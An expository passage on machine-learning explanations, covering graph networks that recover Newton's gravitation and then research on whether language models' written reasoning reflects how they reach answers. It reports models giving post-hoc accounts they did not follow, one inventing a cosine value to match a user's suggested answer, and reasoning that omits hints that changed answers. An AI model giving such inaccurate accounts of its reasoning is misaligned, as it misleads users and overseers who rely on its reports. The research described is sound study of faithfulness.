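In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Pablo Lemos and colleagues applied the method to real observations. They trained a graph network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. Symbolic regression on the edge function then produced a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. The method also estimated the masses, which the researchers hadn't supplied. A simulation using the formula and a newly fitted set of masses closely followed the true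 orbits.

They had also built in Newton's second law, so a body's acceleration was the total force divided by its mass, and his third law, so two bodies always pulled on each other equally and in opposite directions. They also required that the force not depend on the pair's position or orientation in space. The network still had to learn from data how the force depends on mass and distance. That was a real discovery, but it completed a theory that was already mostly built in.

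Splitting the problem in two also meant the search needed much less computation. A program searching for the formula directly in the orbits would have to simulate the solar system for each candidate, with suitable masses for every body. With the edge function, it only has to compare numbers in a table.

We can use the extracted formula in two deductions. Together with the planets' masses and positions, it implies how the planets will move, and because it is Newton's law, this is as good a DN explanation of an orbit as physicists have ever had. It also explains the network's predictions, at least approximately, because the network calculates them from the edge function. The close match between the final simulation and the true orbits supports only the first explanation, because the researchers had refitted the masses by then and the simulation was no longer a copy of the network.

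Good predictions also leave some of the theory open. In Newton's law, the acceleration of a moon at distance r from a planet of mass M is

a = GM/r²

The moon's own mass has cancelled out, so it affects only the motion of other bodies, and for a small moon this effect is tiny. A network could therefore store a badly wrong mass for the moon and still predict its orbit well. Doubling every mass and halving G would not change any of the orbits.

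*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) reports a later attempt in which the network had to find the relevant quantities as well as the equations. The network learned how a body moves under gravity from various starting distances, and two hidden quantities were enough. Each was a weighted sum of distance and velocity rather than either one alone.

A law in terms of such mixtures can be hard to recognise. For a body falling straight towards a star, let r be the distance, v the rate at which r changes, and −k/r² the acceleration. In suitable units, a network might keep track of h₁ = r + v and h₂ = r − v instead. Newton's law then becomes

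rate of change of h₁ = (h₁ − h₂)/2 − 4k/(h₁ + h₂)²
rate of change of h₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2 + 4k/(h₁ + h₂)²

These equations are as true as Newton's and have the same consequences. Someone who knows what h₁ and h₂ are can recover the familiar law from these equations with a little algebra. Someone who doesn't know could still deduce the network's outputs, but would have no reason to think the equations were about gravity.

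### What a language model writes about its own answer

People can ask a language model for an explanation. The model will nearly always write one, often citing general principles, and the explanation may be a valid deduction.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared such an explanation with what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. They studied a more readable stand-in for the network and tested their findings by altering activity in the network itself. The calculation ran along parallel routes. One estimated the sum as near 92, and another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that it ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

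When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This proves that 36 + 59 = 95 and explains why 95 is the right answer, but it doesn't explain why the model produced that answer, since the network hadn't carried anything. The model had learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and had separately learned to add.

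That explanation came after the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering. The written steps can help cause the answer, in which case they belong among the premises of a true explanation, but they don't always. In another of Lindsey's examples, the model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of a very large number. It couldn't calculate the cosine, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, apparently by working backwards from 4.

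Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is accurate without looking inside the network. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer because of the hint, an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

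These hints were easy to use, so the models didn't need to write anything down to follow them. Later in 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to decode. This time the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. Written steps therefore seem to be a better guide to how a model got its answer when it couldn't have done so without them.

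In a study published in October 2025, Lindsey also tested whether a model can report on its internal states. He added the pattern of activity for a concept to a network while it was running, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. This is some evidence that a model's reports can depend on the states they describe, though in most trials they did not. Newer models have since replaced all those in these studies, and the percentages may not hold for them.

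### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a model's written reasoning can meet a much higher standard. By 2026, AI systems were writing proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a separate program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The theorem is proved if the check succeeds and the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof.

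The proof doesn't explain why the system produced it, although it is a deduction from general statements and may help people see why the theorem is true. Two systems with entirely different weights could write the same proof, and so could a program that tried random combinations of symbols for long enough. The axioms also imply many theorems that a given system fails to prove, so they can't explain why it proves the others. To explain that, we need the weights, the prompt and the details of the machine, just as we do when a classifier labels a mammogram.
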